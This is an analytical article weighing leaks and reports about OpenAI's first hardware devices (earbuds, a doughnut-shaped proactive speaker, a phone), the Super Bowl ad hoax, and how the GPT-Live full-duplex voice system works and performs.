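On 12 January 2026, the supply-chain leaker Smart Pikachu posted on X that OpenAI's "To-go" hardware project was now "confirmed" to be a special audio product to replace AirPods, Apple's wireless earbuds. SoundGuys' *The race for AI earbuds just got real* (2026) reproduces the post, which updates an earlier report about the project. "Confirmed" is a strong word here, because the post begins "Hearing fresh detail", which suggests that the leaker was passing on what other people had said.

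Outlets disagreed about what the post described. SoundGuys took it to mean a metal "eggstone" case holding two pill-shaped earbuds that rest behind the ear. Wareable, in *Supply chain rumors suggest OpenAI is moving production to Vietnam*, thought that most of the hardware would sit behind the outer ear, as in some hearing aids, with smaller parts that detach from it. Wareable's version would leave more room for a battery, shed heat better and keep the ear canal free, all of which would help a device that listens all day.

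The leaker was more specific about the components. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods* lists a 2-nanometre chip like those in advanced smartphones, with Samsung's Exynos as the front-runner. A second chip would control an iPhone by giving commands to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which would make an OpenAI product dependent on a competitor's software. A diagram posted with the leak also labelled a window for detecting electrical signals from muscles, and an ultrasonic transmitter and receiver. The parts would cost nearly as much as a phone's.

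The leaker said Foxconn would make the device, which would launch in September, with 40 to 50 million units in the first year. The leaker also said Foxconn had been told to prepare for five OpenAI devices by the end of 2028, including a pen and a home device.

Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese business newspaper, had reported part of the manufacturing story earlier in January, citing supply-chain sources. According to The Decoder's *Project Gumdrop*, the newspaper said that OpenAI had moved its first device from Luxshare to Foxconn to avoid manufacturing in China. OpenAI had not finished designing the device, which might become either a smart pen or a portable audio product. Wareable took the move to Foxconn as a sign that the project had got past prototypes, which is hard to reconcile with a product that might still have become a pen.

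Economic Daily News may therefore be a separate source for the Foxconn claim, but it is much weaker support for the other claims. TechSpot credited the newspaper with the September date and the figure of 40 to 50 million only after Lehane's interview, when the leaker's numbers had been public for a week. The newspaper may have had its own source or simply repeated the post.

Little more than a week after the leak, Saleem's *OpenAI Says Its First Consumer AI Device* combined it with Lehane's remarks in a headline that said OpenAI expected to sell up to 50 million units in the first year. Lehane had given no figure. The number came from a leaker's claim about factory plans, and SoundGuys had described it as a production volume, not a sales forecast.

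### How the claims have held up

Smart Pikachu revised the story within a month. On 6 February, Android Authority's *OpenAI may turn on a Dime* (2026) reported the leaker's new claim that the earbuds would be sold as Dime and that OpenAI would start with a simpler model because memory shortages had made the phone-like version too expensive. Headphonesty's *OpenAI Earbuds* (2026) quotes the leaker as promising an "audio only version for 2026", with the phone-like version to follow when parts became cheaper.

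The revision was plausible, since plans change and memory prices were high, but it also made the January claims harder to test. A plain earbud without the powerful chip would no longer prove the leaker wrong. The leaker also cited a Chinese patent filing as evidence for the name, which is odd because patents protect inventions and designs, while companies normally register brand names as trademarks.

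| Smart Pikachu's claim | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is developing an audio wearable | MacRumors lists earbuds as a possible later product | Weakly supported |
| The wearable has priority over other devices | The Information and Bloomberg both put a speaker first | Contradicted |
| Egg-like metal case, pill-shaped parts behind the ear | None from a separate source | Never tested |
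| 2-nanometre chip and phone-like parts | The leaker moved them to a later model | Never tested |
| Second chip that commands Siri | None | Never tested |
| Foxconn as manufacturer | No sign of production by any company | Never tested |
| 40 to 50 million units in the first year | No product on sale | Never tested |
| Launch in September 2026 | No earbud appeared | Contradicted |
| Five devices by the end of 2028 | Bloomberg counted roughly five in development | Partly supported |

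The volume was the least believable part of the leak, given that Apple sold only about six million original iPhones in a little over a year. The leaker may still have accurately reported a real figure, since customers sometimes quote suppliers an ambitious volume to secure factory capacity or a better price.

### The court statement

Tang Tan's June 2025 declaration that the device was neither in-ear nor wearable may not rule out Sweetpea. The fuller quotation in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO* shows that Tan was talking only about the prototype Altman had mentioned in the video announcing the io purchase. io told the court only that "the first product it intends to offer" was not an in-ear device. Evans Hankey denied only that there were current plans for a "custom-molded earpiece", which is what iyO makes.

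A device worn behind the ear might not count as "in-ear", but it is still wearable, so Sweetpea cannot have been the prototype Tan described on either reading of the leak. It could have been a second product, or OpenAI could have changed its mind in the seven months between the declaration and the leak about which to release first.

The same court papers show that io was seriously interested in headphones and ear shape. Marwan Rammah, an engineer there, ordered iyO's headphones in March 2025 and told the court that they were one of at least 30 models io bought around that time. He also suggested buying a database of ear scans from iyO's supplier as a "helpful starting point on ergonomics", according to 9to5Mac's *‘Not a wearable’, court documents detail OpenAI’s plans*. The purchases and the careful wording don't establish that io planned an in-ear device, though 9to5Mac concluded that it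 "obviously" did. Rammah said io wanted to understand the current state of audio products, which a team designing any device that people talk to would have reason to do.

9to5Mac also corrected its article about the "not a wearable" statement on the night of publication, adding the word "first" in two places. Without that word, io seemed to have ruled out wearables altogether, and any later report of an earbud would have made it look as if someone was lying.

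Altman's declaration in the case makes it more plausible that there were separate products. He said that the collaboration with Ive, which took the name io in the summer of 2023, was meant to develop "a family of devices". Most likely, Smart Pikachu heard about a real audio project but was wrong about its place in the order of release. OpenAI could also have changed its plan in late 2025 and later reversed the change, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

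Three days after the report of a simpler Dime for 2026, OpenAI told the court that its first device would ship in February 2027. Whether or not that device was an earbud, nobody could have bought it in 2026.

### A pen, a pendant, a lamp, glasses and a phone

The claim about a pen comes mainly from the Economic Daily News report of early January 2026. According to that report, the pen would have a microphone and a camera, send handwritten notes straight to ChatGPT, and launch in 2026 or 2027. Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming* repeated a rumour that the pen, codenamed Gumdrop, was the size of Apple's tiny iPod Shuffle music player and had no screen. The Information had also listed a pen among OpenAI's projects, along with a pin, glasses and a desktop speaker, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s first AI gadgets could be coming soon*. OpenAI therefore probably considered a pen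 at some point, but Bloomberg's summer reports, as relayed by other outlets, concentrate on other products.

The lamp and the glasses have better sourcing but later dates. According to MacRumors, The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was exploring both, that neither would be ready before 2028 and that the company might cancel either one. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 14 July that mentioned the pendant. Bloomberg gave no date for it and wrote only that OpenAI had shown interest in home robots and had "explored" wearables including a pendant, which could mean as little as a meeting and a few mock-ups.

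The phone is the most surprising item, because Altman and Ive had told employees they did not want to make a device with a screen. That rules out an ordinary phone, at least as the first product. But in April 2026 the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo described an OpenAI "AI agent phone", in which an assistant that continuously follows what the user is doing would replace separate apps. According to MacRumors, Kuo argued that only a phone captures a person's location, activity and communications in real time, and that OpenAI could offer a complete agent only by controlling both the hardware and the operating system.

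Kuo first expected mass production of the phone in 2028, then moved the estimate up to the first half of 2027, citing OpenAI's planned stock market listing and growing competition. Kuo also named Qualcomm as a possible chip partner before settling on MediaTek as the likely sole supplier. Luxshare would assemble the phone, and shipments could reach about 30 million over 2027 and 2028 combined, well below what Smart Pikachu had claimed for earbuds in a single year. *OpenAI's Smartphone Push* (2026), a May summary by the analysis firm TechInsights, also gave 2027 but called the phone "rumored", so it adds little independent support.

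Kuo's reports don't necessarily contradict Altman and Ive, who may have been describing the first device while Kuo was describing a later one. Bloomberg's July report supports that reading, since it placed "a mobile AI device capable of replacing the smartphone" among OpenAI's longer-term plans. But it fits Kuo's timetable less well. If mass production starts by June 2027, the phone would follow the speaker by a few months, which is not what "longer-term" usually means.

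In July 2026, Greg Brockman referred to a "family of devices," the phrase Altman had used in court a year earlier. The remark confirms that OpenAI planned more than one product. But as Gangwar noted, Brockman would not say what form the devices might take, so the remark did not settle whether the first would be an earbud.

Bloomberg reported in July that the speaker was one of roughly five products OpenAI had been developing, which is similar to Smart Pikachu's claim of five devices by the end of 2028. The match slightly supports the leaker's claim, but neither full list is public, so they may not contain the same five products. By then, press reports had mentioned a speaker, earbuds, a pen, a pin, a pendant, a lamp, glasses and a phone. That makes seven products even if the pin and the pendant are one project. Some of these have probably been dropped or never got beyond an early study, and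 one or two may never have existed.

### The Super Bowl advertisement

As the Super Bowl ended on 8 February 2026, a fake advertisement spread online that appeared to show the actor Alexander Skarsgård with OpenAI's first device. He wore silver earbuds and picked up a shiny, pebble-shaped case, and the video carried the slogan "Dime. Almost time", according to Far Out's *OpenAI denounce hoax Alexander Skarsgård Super Bowl advert*. A frustrated employee had supposedly leaked the video while complaining on Reddit that OpenAI had pulled the advertisement at the last minute.

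The story stopped being credible once people looked at who had posted it. Lawler (2026), in *OpenAI's supposedly 'leaked' Super Bowl ad*, searched the Internet Archive for the deleted Reddit account and found that its owner had been trying to expand a bookkeeping business in Santa Monica a year earlier. The account that claimed to have found the video was brand new.

The supporting evidence was also false. Gillian Follett, a reporter at the trade publication Ad Age, said that a headline carrying her name, about OpenAI changing its Super Bowl plans, was fake. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, described a fake website built to support the same claim. The video, the headline and the website were probably parts of one campaign, though someone who saw all three might have taken them for independent sources.

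Someone was also offering people money to promote the supposed OpenAI ad. About a week before the game, Max Weinbach, who comments on technology on X, received an email asking him to promote a post about an OpenAI teaser with Skarsgård, apparently along with a real payment of $1,146.12. Business Insider's *An OpenAI ad hoax mystery just got a new twist* reports that three content creators said a marketing agency called BrandWorks had offered them money to post about a campaign "in partnership with OpenAI". Thousands of posts followed, some with more than 100,000 views, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian was among those who shared the video.

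Skarsgård's representatives told Business Insider that the actor had starred in the video, and they supplied a behind-the-scenes clip. The footage was not AI-generated, but its supposed connection to OpenAI was false. Checking for AI generation, as many people would have done, would therefore have been misleading. It would have been more useful to ask who commissioned the video, which remains unclear.

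The name Dime made the video look credible to anyone who had read the leak two days before. But the match is very weak evidence that the video was real, because a hoaxer could have read the same leak. The timing is a bit strange, since the paid promotion began several days before Android Authority reported the name. The hoaxers could have added the slogan late or seen the same patent filing.

OpenAI's denial was unusually firm. Brockman called the story "fake news", a spokesperson called it "totally fake", and the company told Marketing Brew (2026) that the video was a hoax. The denial deserves much more weight than a refusal to comment because it was specific, came from named people, and could have been disproved by a single leaked contract. But it covered only the advertisement, not whether OpenAI was developing earbuds.

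The Sweetpea leak does better than the advertisement on most of these checks. The leaker has an established account, no payments have come to light, and court records show io's interest in headphones. But independent confirmation is weak, and the leak's clearest prediction, a September launch, was wrong.

### How attention moved to the speaker

The Information had listed the speaker among OpenAI's projects before the earbud story faded, so the speaker was not a late replacement for the earbuds. On 20 February, less than two weeks after the fake advertisement, MacRumors relayed The Information's report that the speaker would come first. Earbud rumours continued after that report, and in June Headphonesty was still discussing what chip the first Dime model would contain.

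Bloomberg's article of 14 July changed the coverage most, because it meant a second newsroom, with its own unnamed sources, was reporting that the first device would be a portable speaker. Bloomberg repeated this in August with more detail about the speaker's shape, as Android Authority reported. A speaker also fits the court papers much better than an earbud does. It isn't a wearable, and a small one matches Altman's description of a product that "fits in your pocket or sits on your desk".

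The two newsrooms may have shared some sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed their accounts. A week after Bloomberg's July article, Herrera still called the device "something of a mystery".

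## What is the smart speaker reported to look like and do?

The latest detailed reports describe a metal ring about the size of a hockey puck, with microphones, a camera, a battery and moving parts, but no screen. Its owner would carry it around the home and talk to it, and it would sometimes speak first. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, and Outlook Business noted in August 2026 that the company had not officially confirmed that the speaker existed.

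The description comes from a February report by The Information and July and August reports by Bloomberg, all based on unnamed sources. No outlet appears to have obtained a photograph. Some pictures in the coverage are AI-generated guesses, including a glossy doughnut that Android Authority credits to ChatGPT.

### How the description built up

The Information first reported that the speaker would have a camera and cost between $200 and $300. The passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device sounds like HomePod 2.0* attributes the price to two people. One of them said the speaker would take in information about its users and surroundings, such as objects on a nearby table or conversations in the room.

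The same report described buying things through the speaker, which would identify the buyer with face recognition similar to the iPhone's Face ID. A speaker without a screen would need some such check because anyone in the room can talk to it and there is nowhere to type a passcode. Published summaries of Bloomberg's later reports mention the camera but not face recognition or purchases, so there is less evidence for this feature than for the camera, though OpenAI may have kept it.

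Bloomberg's July report, quoted at length in M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's Chat Robot*, added the battery, the moving parts and a much fuller list of functions. The speaker would control smart-home appliances, play media, answer questions, respond to messages and give access to the rest of ChatGPT. A more advanced version of GPT-Live, the voice system OpenAI introduced in July, would run its conversations. OpenAI reportedly thinks the speaker's personality will be its defining feature and wants the movement to make it seem "alive and not just an object responding to commands".

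According to the same report, people inside OpenAI call the product a computer built for AI, meant to make busy people more productive. That fits slightly oddly with the rest of the description, which presents it as a companion, because a productivity tool should presumably go quiet after finishing a job rather than keep its user company.

The August report described a doughnut-shaped speaker about the size of a hockey puck, which is three inches across and one inch thick, so it would fit in one hand. Cult of Mac's *OpenAI's first smart speaker could come with a bizarre doughnut design* quotes Bloomberg as saying it would work in the hand, on a nightstand or on a kitchen counter. In *OpenAI's Device All About the 'O'?*, Siegler suggested that the hole lets the whole object serve as a handle, which would suit Ive, who put handles on several Apple computers. Siegler could not work out where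 the camera would go or which parts would move, and neither is publicly known.

Bloomberg also reported in August that OpenAI had discussed charging $300 to $400, according to 9to5Mac's *Report shares new pricing and design details about OpenAI's first device*. The price may have risen by about $100 after February, and high-quality metal and moving parts could explain part of the increase. But the two figures came from different newsrooms, and a price under discussion can still change.

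The timing of the Bloomberg reports calls for some caution. The first appeared four days after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and the second on the day OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Both included the claim that the speaker was unlike anything Apple sells. Siegler thought the July report felt "awfully like a coordinated leak". If the sources had OpenAI's approval to talk, they probably knew the shape and main components and had little to gain by inventing them. Their claims about how lifelike the speaker will feel are closer to advertising.

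No substantially new description of the speaker seems to have appeared since August. Gurman's December report about the Dots agents was more about software than hardware.

### An evening with the speaker

The following scene combines details from the reports with some invented household circumstances. OpenAI has not demonstrated anything like it.

Suppose the owner carries the speaker from the laundry room to the kitchen, puts it on the counter next to some eggs, a leek and a piece of cheese, and asks what to make for dinner. Lights on the ring show that the speaker is listening. The microphones pick up the question and the camera captures the food, so the owner doesn't have to list the ingredients.

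The assistant combines the question with what it has learned about its owner. Earlier conversations have shown that the owner hates washing up, and an email mentions that a friend who doesn't eat cheese is coming to dinner. The assistant suggests a cheese-free leek omelette made in one pan. Parts of the ring move while it answers. When the owner interrupts to say there is no butter, the assistant can change the recipe mid-sentence because the voice system can listen while it talks.

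The speaker might make suggestions without being asked. For example, while playing music on a bedside table, it might suggest that its owner go to bed early because the assistant found a meeting at eight the next morning in the owner's email. OpenAI gave employees almost the same example in an internal presentation, according to MacRumors.

The accounts differ slightly on what the speaker's lights and movement mean. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026) says the lights show that the device is listening and the movement shows that it is responding. The Next Web's *OpenAI's first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves* says the moving parts show both. The Bloomberg passage that Siegler quotes links movement only to responding and interacting, so the MacRumors account is probably more accurate.

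A more important uncertainty is what would make the speaker start listening. It might wait for a spoken phrase, as most smart speakers do, or for a touch, or it might listen more or less continuously and detect when someone is addressing it. It is also unclear whether the camera would run all the time or only after a request. The bedtime suggestion could be based on email alone, but to detect that its owner keeps staying up late, the speaker would have to monitor the room when nobody was talking to it.

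### What "proactive" means

In the reports, "proactive" means that the speaker offers help without being asked. Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI wants it to anticipate needs, bring up useful information and become an expert on its owner. iDrop News' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Project Isn't a Wearable* says that the speaker's suggestions would cover exercise routines as well as bedtime, and that OpenAI calls the approach "Goal-Oriented AI".

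An ordinary alarm also goes off unprompted, but its owner chose the time and purpose in advance. A proactive assistant would have to infer that the meeting matters, that sleep would help and that ten o'clock is a good time to mention it. Even if it were right about the meeting and the sleep, a badly timed suggestion could be annoying.

The speaker could learn from email that its owner has a meeting at eight, while its camera and microphones could pick up habits that email wouldn't reveal, such as the owner usually being awake until two. Observing such habits would explain why OpenAI wants these sensors in a product whose main purpose is conversation, and it fits the contextual awareness that Altman promised in 2025. It also accounts for much of the unease about the product.

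At least one existing device works partly in this way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, points to ElliQ, a companion for older adults that Intuition Robotics first released in 2022. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and prompts its owner several times a day with jokes or questions. It adapts to its owner over time and helps track appointments, heart rate and blood pressure. OpenAI's internal description of its speaker as "the first of its kind" therefore needs some qualification, although ElliQ serves a much narrower group.

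### Comparison with an ordinary smart speaker

The table compares the reported design with a typical screenless speaker from Amazon, Google or Apple.

| Feature | Typical smart speaker | OpenAI's speaker, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cable | Rechargeable battery, but can stay plugged in |
| Music, questions, home control | Yes | Yes |
| Camera | No | Yes, with other sensors |
| Movement | None | Parts that move during a response |
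| Conversation | Mostly short commands, though newer assistants allow longer exchanges | Free-flowing, with interruptions |
| Knowledge of the owner | Mainly settings, linked accounts and past requests | Also emails, habits and surroundings |
| Help without a request | Mostly alarms and reminders the owner has set | Suggestions the assistant works out for itself |
| Purchases | By voice on some models | With face recognition, according to The Information only |
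| Price | Often $100 or less | $300 to $400 under discussion |

Several of these differences are smaller than they look. Sonos has sold battery-powered speakers with voice assistants since 2019, though Android Authority thought that a battery and no display would set OpenAI's speaker apart from what Google, Apple and Amazon offer. Smart displays, which are essentially smart speakers with screens, often have cameras. Apple is reportedly working on a home hub with a camera, face recognition and a seven-inch square screen, as well as a version on a robotic arm that repositions itself as people talk to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*.

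Rival speakers are also catching up in conversational ability. Google released a speaker designed for its Gemini models in June 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that critics liked its more natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions and could get confused. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Reportedly Working on AI-Powered Mobile Smart Speaker* considered existing products lacklustre enough to leave room for a newcomer. It noted that Amazon's improved assistant, Alexa+, requires a Prime membership or a separate subscription, and that Google charges for free-flowing conversation.

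OpenAI might charge for a subscription on top of the purchase price, and the speaker already looks expensive without one. Engadget's *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400* called the price "ambitiously high". Apple introduced its second-generation HomePod, a much larger speaker that it sells largely on sound quality, at $299 in 2023. A puck-sized ring is unlikely to match the HomePod for music, so buyers would be paying mostly for the assistant.

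### A better Alexa?

Several critics concluded that OpenAI was building an improved smart speaker, not a successor to the phone. Cult of Mac's *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* argued that an iPhone with Apple's new Siri is already a portable assistant that can play audio, answer questions and control a home. Its owner has already paid for it, so the speaker would have to do those jobs noticeably better, or do something the phone can't, to justify another $300.

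Lance Ulanoff was harsher in TechRadar's *Relax, Apple, OpenAI and its rumored AI smart speaker plans*, calling it a speaker "nobody wants". Ulanoff argues that people have had smart speakers for years and have settled on a few uses, mainly music, simple questions and control of lights and other appliances. A more talkative speaker doesn't necessarily change that. The objection is serious, but people formed these habits with assistants that could do little else, so the habits are weaker evidence of how people would use one that could deal with their email. Ulanoff also expected people to be uncomfortable with a speaker that watches and moves.

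MacRumors (2026) reported in July that OpenAI does not see Apple's HomePod speakers as comparable to its product. The claim is second-hand, and because Apple is suing OpenAI, OpenAI has a legal as well as a commercial reason to stress the differences. It also doesn't address Ulanoff's point, because a product can be quite unlike a HomePod and still end up playing music and setting timers.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, offers better support for OpenAI's position. In a passage quoted by Siegler, Gruber argued that a device with lights, cameras and moving parts sounds like a robot companion, and that calling it a smart speaker misses the point much as it would with R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot. He had no interest in an OpenAI speaker for music and podcasts but thought a handheld robot could be very good. The main thing missing was the ability to move around by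 itself. On this view, the speaker would be worth buying for its personality, which nobody outside the project can judge from a leaked description.

The speaker Bloomberg described would stay in the home, and the reported smartphone replacement is a separate, later project. The complaint that the speaker is no successor to the phone is therefore a weak objection to the product, though it is a fair response to Altman, who had promised a device as revolutionary as the iPhone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Investors also seem to have distinguished the speaker from a phone replacement in July. The Next Web reported that shares in Sonos fell more than 10% in late trading after Bloomberg's article, before recovering some of the loss, while Apple's slipped by less than 1%.

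## How does the voice system work, and why did OpenAI rebuild it?

People would have to control a speaker without a screen almost entirely by voice, and at the start of 2026 OpenAI's voice models were probably not good enough for that. Around 1 January, The Information reported that OpenAI had spent two months merging engineering, product and research teams to improve its audio models. Axon (2026) summarised the report for Ars Technica in *OpenAI reorganizes some teams to build audio-based AI hardware products*. OpenAI planned to announce a new audio model in the first quarter of 2026 as a step towards a voice-based device.

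According to The Decoder's *OpenAI merges internal teams to fix audio AI accuracy gap*, current and former employees said that OpenAI's audio models were less accurate and slower to respond than its text models. A team led by Kundan Kumar, a researcher who came from the chatbot company Character.AI, was developing a new architecture that would sound more natural and emotional, answer more accurately and handle real-time back-and-forth.

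Few ChatGPT users chose to talk to it, which is awkward for a company planning a device that people can use only by talking. Part of the reason may have been that ChatGPT could give a worse answer to a hard question asked aloud than to the same question typed. Late in 2025, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported that text chats could use the latest model, GPT-5.1, while voice chats still ran on a different one. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the voice model that OpenAI replaced in July 2026 as "GPT-4o era", which dates its design to around 2024.

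### Chains and speech-to-speech models

ChatGPT's original voice feature was a chain of separate models, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Suppose a user groans, "Oh great, it's raining again." A chain handles the remark in four steps:

1. Software waits for silence. Once the user has been quiet for a set time, perhaps half a second, it treats the turn as finished.
2. A speech-to-text model transcribes the recording.
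3. A language model reads the transcript and writes a reply.
4. A text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud.

The language model receives the words but not the groan, so it could easily misinterpret the user as pleased about the rain. A transcript of one person's turn also doesn't show that they were talking over someone, and each step in the chain takes time.

A speech-to-speech model processes audio without first transcribing it. It divides sound into short slices and represents each slice as tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of sounds, much as a text model's tokens are pieces of words. The model predicts which audio tokens should come next, and a decoder turns them back into sound. Nonverbal sounds such as a groan are still present in the tokens, so they can affect the reply.

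OpenAI brought this design to ChatGPT in 2024 with Advanced Voice Mode, which was faster and smoother than the chain but still worked in turns. Like the chain, it began by waiting for the user to stop speaking. It judged this by silence, so a short pause or some background noise could make it interrupt.

The older design also had an advantage, because a chain can use any text model in the middle and improves whenever that model does. When OpenAI compared its voice systems in July 2026, its example of the chained mode ran on GPT-5.5 Instant, a far newer model than the one behind Advanced Voice Mode. A user willing to wait longer for a reply might well have got better answers from the chain. Speech-to-speech models tend to lag behind text models partly because developers have much more text than recorded conversation to train on.

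A chain is also easier to check, because the complete reply exists as text that a filter can scan and block before anyone hears it. With a speech-to-speech model, the user may hear the first half of a harmful sentence before a safety system detects the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new models, describes checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The record of what was said is also less certain, and OpenAI warns users that the transcript of a voice chat may not exactly match the conversation.

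### Where the delay comes from

The table gives illustrative figures for the wait between a user's last word and the first sound of the reply. They are not measurements of any OpenAI product. The figures are based on each system starting work as early as it can, for example by transcribing while the user is still talking. The last column is for a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time.

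| Source of delay (illustrative, in milliseconds) | Chain | Turn-based speech-to-speech | Full duplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence needed to end the turn | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Transcribing the last words | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Producing the start of the reply | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Synthesising the first sound | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Network and playback | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,000 | 300 |

People reply much faster. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 200 milliseconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. The chain in the table takes seven times as long as the human average, and the turn-based model takes five times as long.

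The largest item in both is the wait for silence, which faster chips would not reduce. A developer could cut it from 600 to 200 milliseconds, but then the assistant would start talking whenever someone paused to find a word. With a longer wait, the assistant interrupts less often but responds more slowly. No single setting is right for everyone, or even for one person who reads out a phone number and then thinks aloud.

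People avoid this choice because they don't wait for silence. Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira noted in 2015 that preparing even a single word takes about 600 milliseconds, three times the usual gap between turns. Listeners must therefore predict how a sentence will end and start planning their answer before it does. A machine that receives the user's words only after the turn is over can't do this.

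OpenAI's chain was slower than the one in the table. When the company introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the earlier voice mode had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, compared with 0.32 seconds for the new model. The GPT-4o figure seems close to human response time, but it may leave out the time spent waiting for silence, which users would notice.

### Listening while speaking

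The term "full duplex" comes from telecommunications. A telephone is full duplex because both people can talk at once, while a walkie-talkie carries only one voice at a time. A full-duplex voice model keeps processing the user's audio stream while it produces its own.

The best public account of how this can work is the paper on Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024 and described as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. Moshi divides time into slices of 80 milliseconds. For each slice, it takes in tokens for the audio from the user's microphone and predicts tokens for its own voice. It also predicts the text of what it is about to say, which makes the speech more coherent. Kyutai called this text an "inner monologue". Kyutai reported a delay of 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice.

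Moshi has no separate detector for the end of a turn. Silence is one of the sounds it can produce, so it waits by predicting silence for another 80 milliseconds. The zero in the table slightly understates the wait, since a good full-duplex model will sometimes pause before replying. But it can wait for a long time after "let me think" and hardly at all after "what time is it?", because its predictions depend on the words as well as the pause.

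The difficult part is deciding what a sound means. While an assistant explains a recipe, the user might murmur "mhmm" to mean carry on, say "hang on" to mean stop, or shout "dinner's ready!" to a child upstairs, which isn't meant for the assistant at all. All three begin as a burst of speech on the user's stream. Stopping at every sound will make the assistant infuriating in a family kitchen, but if it ignores too much, the user can't interrupt it.

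The assistant also has to make such sounds itself. Linguists call a listener's "mhmm" or "yeah" a backchannel. It shows attention without taking over the conversation, but it sounds like an interruption if it comes in the middle of a word and like boredom if it comes two seconds late. A turn-based system cannot produce one at the right moment because it must stay silent until the user has finished.

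Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues published a test of these skills, Full-Duplex-Bench, in 2025. They played recordings to several systems to test how each handled a pause in mid-thought, a chance to murmur agreement, the end of a turn and an interruption. They mainly measured how often a system took over the conversation, which is a mistake during a pause but correct after a finished question. Moshi took over in about 98% of the pauses, compared with roughly a quarter to a third for Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant. But Moshi replied faster after a finished turn, taking about a quarter of a second, while Gemini Live took about 1.3 seconds.

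Moshi responded quickly partly because it rarely stayed silent, so a short delay alone is poor evidence that a model converses well. Its answers were also weak, because it was a fairly small model that had to do all its reasoning while speaking. Full duplex removed the silent wait but did little to narrow the gap between audio and text models, which was OpenAI's other problem.

### What OpenAI released in July

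OpenAI responded by splitting the work between models. On 8 July 2026 it released GPT-Live, with GPT-Live-1 as the main version for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. GPT-Live processes incoming sound while producing its own and can decide many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a stronger text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5.

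Suppose a user asks for the last train home from a concert. GPT-Live can say that it is checking and send the question, with the context of the conversation, to GPT-5.5. The search takes as long as it would in a text chat, but the user can keep talking to GPT-Live in the meantime. If the user mentions that the concert might overrun, GPT-Live can respond. When the result arrives, GPT-Live works it into the conversation.

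This arrangement recovers the main advantage of the chain, because OpenAI can replace the text model without retraining the voice model. It has already done so for developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that when OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September, it offered the newer GPT-6 Astra as one of the text models. Developers can also use another company's model. One customer told OpenAI that switching from a chain had let it delete 23,000 lines of code, much of which presumably coordinated the separate steps.

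The weak point is the decision to delegate, because GPT-Live has to identify a question as hard before it can pass it on. If it doesn't, the user gets the voice model's own answer in the same assured tone. OpenAI says in the system card that the GPT-Live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, so there is still a gap between audio and text models, which GPT-Live hides well when delegation works.

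Other developers had tried both halves of the design before OpenAI. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists several precedents besides Moshi. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni had separate "thinker" and "talker" components trained as one system. Thinking Machines Lab had paired a model for live interaction with another that reasoned in the background. OpenAI's achievement was to make the combination available to a very large number of people.

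GPT-Live can also translate live, and it will slow down or keep quiet on request. Willison, who had used a preview for a few weeks, called it "very impressive".

### Did the rebuild meet its aims?

GPT-Live seems more natural than Advanced Voice Mode, the system it replaced. OpenAI had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with both systems, and participants preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and the mini version 69.2% of the time. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, against a model from the GPT-4o era, so the result shows a large improvement on an ageing product but not that GPT-Live is better than Google's assistant.

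In the September results, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, another OpenAI voice model for developers, and took its turn much faster. Speak, a company that makes a language-learning app, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. That figure comes from a customer in a product announcement, so it deserves some skepticism, but it is still relevant because language learners pause often and silence detectors interrupt them the most.

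The gains in accuracy are enormous on paper:

| OpenAI's test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert-level science questions) | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 0.7% | 75.2% |

Most of this improvement comes from GPT-5.5. BrowseComp in particular barely tests the voice model, since the hard part is searching. Users may not care which model produced a correct answer, but the January report described audio models that lagged in both accuracy and speed. These scores come from the setting in which GPT-5.5 spends the most time thinking, so they don't show that users can get the best answers quickly. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed latency measurements at launch.

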